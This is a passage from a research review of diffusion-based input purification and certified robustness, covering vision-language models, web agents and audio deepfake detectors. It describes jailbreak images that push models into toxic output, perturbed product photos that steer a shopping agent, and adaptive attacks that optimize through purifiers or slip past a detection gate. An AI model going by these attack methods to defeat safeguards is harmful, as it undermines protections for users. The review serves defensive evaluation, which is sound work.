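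Guided purifiers are harder to certify because the submitted picture influences every denoising step, not just the noisy starting point. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) treat each guided step as a noisy measurement of the picture. They add up the influence of all the steps with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much an output can reveal about its input. Their certificate covers the whole process from pure noise to the final image. On ImageNet, they report gains in both clean accuracy and certified accuracy against l2 attacks.

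### Objections and replies

The radii are small, and a larger σ lowers clean accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has 88.6% accuracy by itself, 77.1% inside a vote with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution pictures stay recognizable under more noise, so σ and the radius can grow with image size, but the l2 length of a fixed l-infinity change also grows with image size.

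A certified accuracy may also be well below the true robust accuracy. At an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified figure above is 65.5%, while the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison scored 85.1% under attack. Because certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, the real gap between the two defenses could be much smaller than 20 points.

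For a service, the main objection is computing time. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture without a denoiser. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. DensePure needs 400 calls to the diffusion model per copy, or 4 million for an ImageNet picture certified with 10,000 copies. Xiao and colleagues describe this as DensePure's limitation and report that 10 runs of 2 steps still give useful accuracy.

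The usual reply is that certification measures a defense, while answering a query takes far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system answered in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. With a one-step diffusion denoiser, 100 copies take 100 diffusion calls, the same number as one run of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so a builder who can run DiffPure can also run a smoothed vote. However, an attacker can use a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain most of the time.

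Gaussian noise also ties the guarantee to the l2 norm. Cohen and colleagues proved that if only the label probabilities are known, the set of provably safe perturbations is exactly an l2 ball. Lecuyer and colleagues used Laplace noise to get a guarantee against l1 attacks, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the argument that doesn't require Gaussian noise or continuous data. But a defender who needs a proof against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value can't get a useful one from the Gaussian methods above, and would have to rely on adversarial training and testing with strong attacks.

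## Cleaning inputs for vision-language models, web agents and audio detectors

Diffusion purifiers now also clean inputs for systems other than small-image classifiers. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. A web agent is a VLM that reads a rendered page and acts on it, for example by choosing a product. An audio deepfake detector predicts whether a recording is real human speech.

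Attackers of these systems usually want a specific outcome, such as toxic text, a sale or a fake voice that passes as genuine. A purifier can prevent that outcome and still leave the user with a wrong answer, so an evaluation should measure the system's accuracy as well as the attacker's success.

### Jailbreak pictures and DiffPure-VLM

An attacker can optimize a picture so that a VLM writes toxic text that its safety training would normally prevent. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested DiffPure against such pictures on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM. They paired each picture with 1,200 difficult prompts and counted an attack as successful if the answer's automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5.

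MiniGPT-4 gave toxic answers to 34.8% of the prompts even with an ordinary picture. An adversarial picture with a budget of 32/255 raised this to 59.4%, and 50 steps of DiffPure lowered it only to 45.5%. Adding random Gaussian noise to the ordinary picture gave almost the same rate, 44.1%. Wang and colleagues found that the differences between the purified and original pixel values were roughly normally distributed. They concluded that DiffPure turns the perturbation into something like Gaussian noise, which the VLM also handles badly. The similar toxicity rates support this better than the distribution does, because a histogram of pixel differences doesn't show where in the picture each difference lies.

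Their remedy, DiffPure-VLM, combines the purifier with a VLM trained to tolerate noise. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general instructions, adding Gaussian noise to 70% of the training images. Fine-tuning took about three hours on one GPU. The table gives the share of toxic answers after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary picture | Adversarial picture, 32/255 | With 50 steps of DiffPure | With 150 steps of DiffPure |
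|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% | 11.9% |

Fine-tuning alone only reduced MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic answers to adversarial pictures from 59.4% to 53.7%, so the model needs the purifier. But the low rate with fine-tuning and the purifier together also depends heavily on the safety examples, which had already halved the toxic answers to ordinary pictures.

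The attack optimized its images against the VLM alone, so these results cover only attackers who don't know about the purifier. DiffPure also looked strong on CIFAR-10 until evaluators optimized attacks through the purifier as well as the classifier.

### DiffCAP's stopping rule

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, let each picture determine how much noise it receives. Their purifier, DiffCAP, uses the image encoder of CLIP, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content:

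1. Add a small amount of noise to the picture, equal to 0.01 of the diffusion time.
2. Encode the noisy picture and compare the result with the encoding from the previous round.
3. Repeat until the cosine similarity of the two encodings reaches 0.96.
4. Denoise the picture with a diffusion model.

They set the threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures. They added noise until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then used the clean group's average score as the threshold.

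A theorem adapted from randomized smoothing supports the method. It states that beyond a certain noise level, the most common label for noisy copies of an attacked picture is the original label. But it assumes that the classifier gives the original label to noisy copies of the clean picture at every noise level, up to almost pure noise. In practice, this can hold only for pictures whose label the classifier would also give to noise. The theorem also doesn't show that the noise reaches the required level before the stopping rule applies.

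DiffCAP restored LLaVA's captioning of attacked images when the attacker was unaware of the purifier. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, an attack with a budget of 4/255 cut LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 3.1 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those people wrote. DiffCAP raised the score to 116.9, compared with 105.0 for DiffPure.

Questions about text in photographs were harder. On unattacked pictures from TextVQA, a benchmark of such questions, LLaVA answered 37.1% correctly without a purifier, 28.3% with DiffCAP and 20.9% with DiffPure.

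Fu and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which tried to make MiniGPT-4 produce a chosen caption. These attacks relied on substitute encoders, and one version also used queries. The similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's caption was 0.73 to 0.76 without the purifier and 0.44 to 0.47 with it. Unattacked pictures scored 0.42, so the attacks mostly failed when the purifier was used, though this measure doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

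Their white-box tests used BPDA at 8/255, with and without EOT. LLaVA's COCO score was 122.2 on clean images, 115.9 under BPDA and 114.9 under BPDA with EOT. These tests are weak evidence of robustness because BPDA doesn't account for which changes the purifier erases. Adding EOT also raised the defended model's score in four of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. EOT averages gradients over random draws, which should normally strengthen an attack on a randomized defense, so the attack probably had no reliable gradient to average.

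### Web pages and small text at full resolution

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests purifiers in front of an agent that runs on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. In its web shop test, the agent must find a requested product among five cards on a 960 by 540 pixel page. The attacker changes the photo on one wrong card by up to 64/255 so that the agent picks that card. Changes of this size are visible, but two people classified the attacked photos at least as accurately as clean ones. The agent also answers TextVQA questions, where the attacker can change the whole picture by up to 8/255.

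Lin and colleagues considered two attackers. The first knows the agent's VLM and the task but not the purifier. Some of this attacker's perturbations are built to survive rescaling and JPEG compression, which photos on real websites go through. The second, an adaptive attacker, also knows the purifier and optimizes through it on the same page the agent will see.

The usual diffusion model accepts pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. DiffPure-VLM resizes every picture to this size, which Wang and colleagues warned may introduce artifacts. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of resizing with Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a purifier that adds more noise to the regions the model attends to most. Resizing lowered clean accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 points, while cutting the picture into overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points. In the web shop, the drops were 16.5 and 3.0 points.

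The 4.0 points also depend on a vote over 20 purified copies. Scored on single runs, the same tiled purifier cost 10.8 points.

Purifying only the background would not avoid this loss of accuracy, because attacks and purification both do their damage in the few pixels that the answer depends on. Purifying just the product photos reduced accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. On TextVQA, an attack restricted to the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 pictures, while one restricted to an equal area without text succeeded on 5% of 21.

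The table gives web-shop accuracy at 64/255. The adaptive attack took 60 steps with two random draws per step. It computed exact gradients through every tile and denoising step using checkpointing, and needed BPDA only for JPEG.

| Cleaner | Clean accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of cleaner | Adaptive attacker | Pages attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
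| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |
| DC, four denoising steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| The same, more noise outside the attended regions | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
| One noise level everywhere, t* = 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |

The purifiers with a preset noise level beat JPEG by a wide margin against both attackers. Against the unaware attacker, DC also beat JPEG and similar cleaners on 273 other pages and on a second VLM.

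To check whether the adaptive attack had run long enough, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages. Accuracy with one noise level everywhere fell from 95% to 80%, so 60 steps were too few and the 50.8% in the table is probably too high. DC's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95%, but this is limited reassurance because the attack had hardly succeeded on those 20 pages to begin with. DC's accuracy on all 60 pages was 57.5%, so if both tests scored pages the same way, its accuracy on the other 40 must have been about 37.5%. Lin and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. The main test took the worst case over a set of perturbations, and the check may have left some of them out.

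They also checked for misleading gradients by varying the attack budget on 10 pages. DC scored 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The increase at 24/255 is half a page, so it means little. Accuracy should generally fall to chance at a budget of half the pixel scale, but that rule doesn't apply directly here because the attacker controls only one of five photos. Neither check covered the variant of DC with more noise, so its 80.8% is the least tested of the high scores.

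SSNI and DiffCAP, which estimate the noise level from the input, did much worse than the purifiers with preset levels. SSNI's estimate barely changed when the attacker used gradual, low-frequency perturbations, which look like ordinary content. Against the unaware attacker on all 60 pages, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%.

### A gate for audio deepfake detectors

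An attacker can add a small perturbation to a synthetic voice recording so that a detector accepts it as genuine. Cleaning the recording is risky because the detector looks for faint traces of speech synthesis, which a strong purifier can remove along with the perturbation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) therefore applies strong purification only when a gate finds signs of an attack.

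Their defense, DGAP, turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and cleans it with a diffusion model for images. If s(v) is the detector's score for "genuine" on recording v, and v′ is a lightly purified copy, the gate computes

d(v) = s(v) − s(v′)

Light purification should disrupt a perturbation and lower the score sharply, but hardly affect an unattacked recording. If d(v) exceeds μ + γσ, DGAP purifies the recording strongly before classifying it. Otherwise, the detector classifies the original. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d on unattacked recordings, and a larger γ means that DGAP strongly purifies fewer recordings.

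The table gives equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Attacker | No defense | DiffPure | DGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | None | 1.17% | 4.11% | 1.83% |
| AASIST | Unaware of the defense | 61.92% | 9.17% | 4.25% |
| AASIST | BPDA with EOT | 64.17% | 26.67% | 25.00% |
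| RawGAT-ST | None | 1.25% | 3.17% | 1.67% |
| RawGAT-ST | Unaware of the defense | 21.04% | 9.25% | 4.33% |
| RawGAT-ST | BPDA with EOT | 23.33% | 14.17% | 13.33% |

The attacks in the table had an l-infinity budget of 0.005 on a waveform scale from −1 to 1. Kayhan and Yan chose BPDA because they considered backpropagation through the diffusion process too demanding. Their adaptive attack took 20 steps with 8 draws per step, on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. DGAP's lead over DiffPure under this attack is only one or two recordings per detector. Rounding the sound values did better than either on AASIST, with an error rate of 16.67%.

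This choice of attack leaves DGAP's robustness uncertain. On CIFAR-10, switching from BPDA to exact gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy by nearly half, so a better attack could well raise DGAP's error rates too. Kayhan and Yan caution that more steps or draws might also raise them. Even their weak adaptive attack often got past the gate, which flagged only 33.3% of the attacked recordings on AASIST, compared with 93.0% when the attacker was unaware of the gate.

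The gate may also make an exact attack easier. A recording that passes it never reaches the strong purifier, so the attacker needs a gradient only through the detector and the light purification. The attacker would raise s(v) and s(v′) together, so that there is no drop for the gate to detect. On AASIST, strong purification takes 280 steps and 42 seconds, while the light version takes 6 seconds, which implies about 40 steps. Attacks on image purifiers already use checkpointing to compute gradients through 100 steps. Until someone runs such an attack on DGAP, its strong results cover only attackers who don't know about the defense.

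### Waiting time

Running time matters more for these systems than for benchmarks of small pictures. Fu and colleagues measured about 1.1 seconds per picture for DiffCAP and 2.3 seconds for DiffPure. On a web-shop page, DC with four denoising steps takes about 1 second per purified copy, and Lin and colleagues combine four copies. DC's original 200-step version takes 46 seconds per copy, or about three minutes per page. An agent would incur this delay on every page it visits. The vote over 20 copies that limits the damage to text takes about 28 seconds per TextVQA picture if the copies run one after another.

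DGAP takes about 8 seconds on average for an unattacked recording with the AASIST detector, because every recording goes through the light purification. That may be acceptable for checking uploaded files but is slow for screening a live call. An attacked recording takes about 45 seconds, so someone could try to overload the service by sending recordings designed to trigger the gate.
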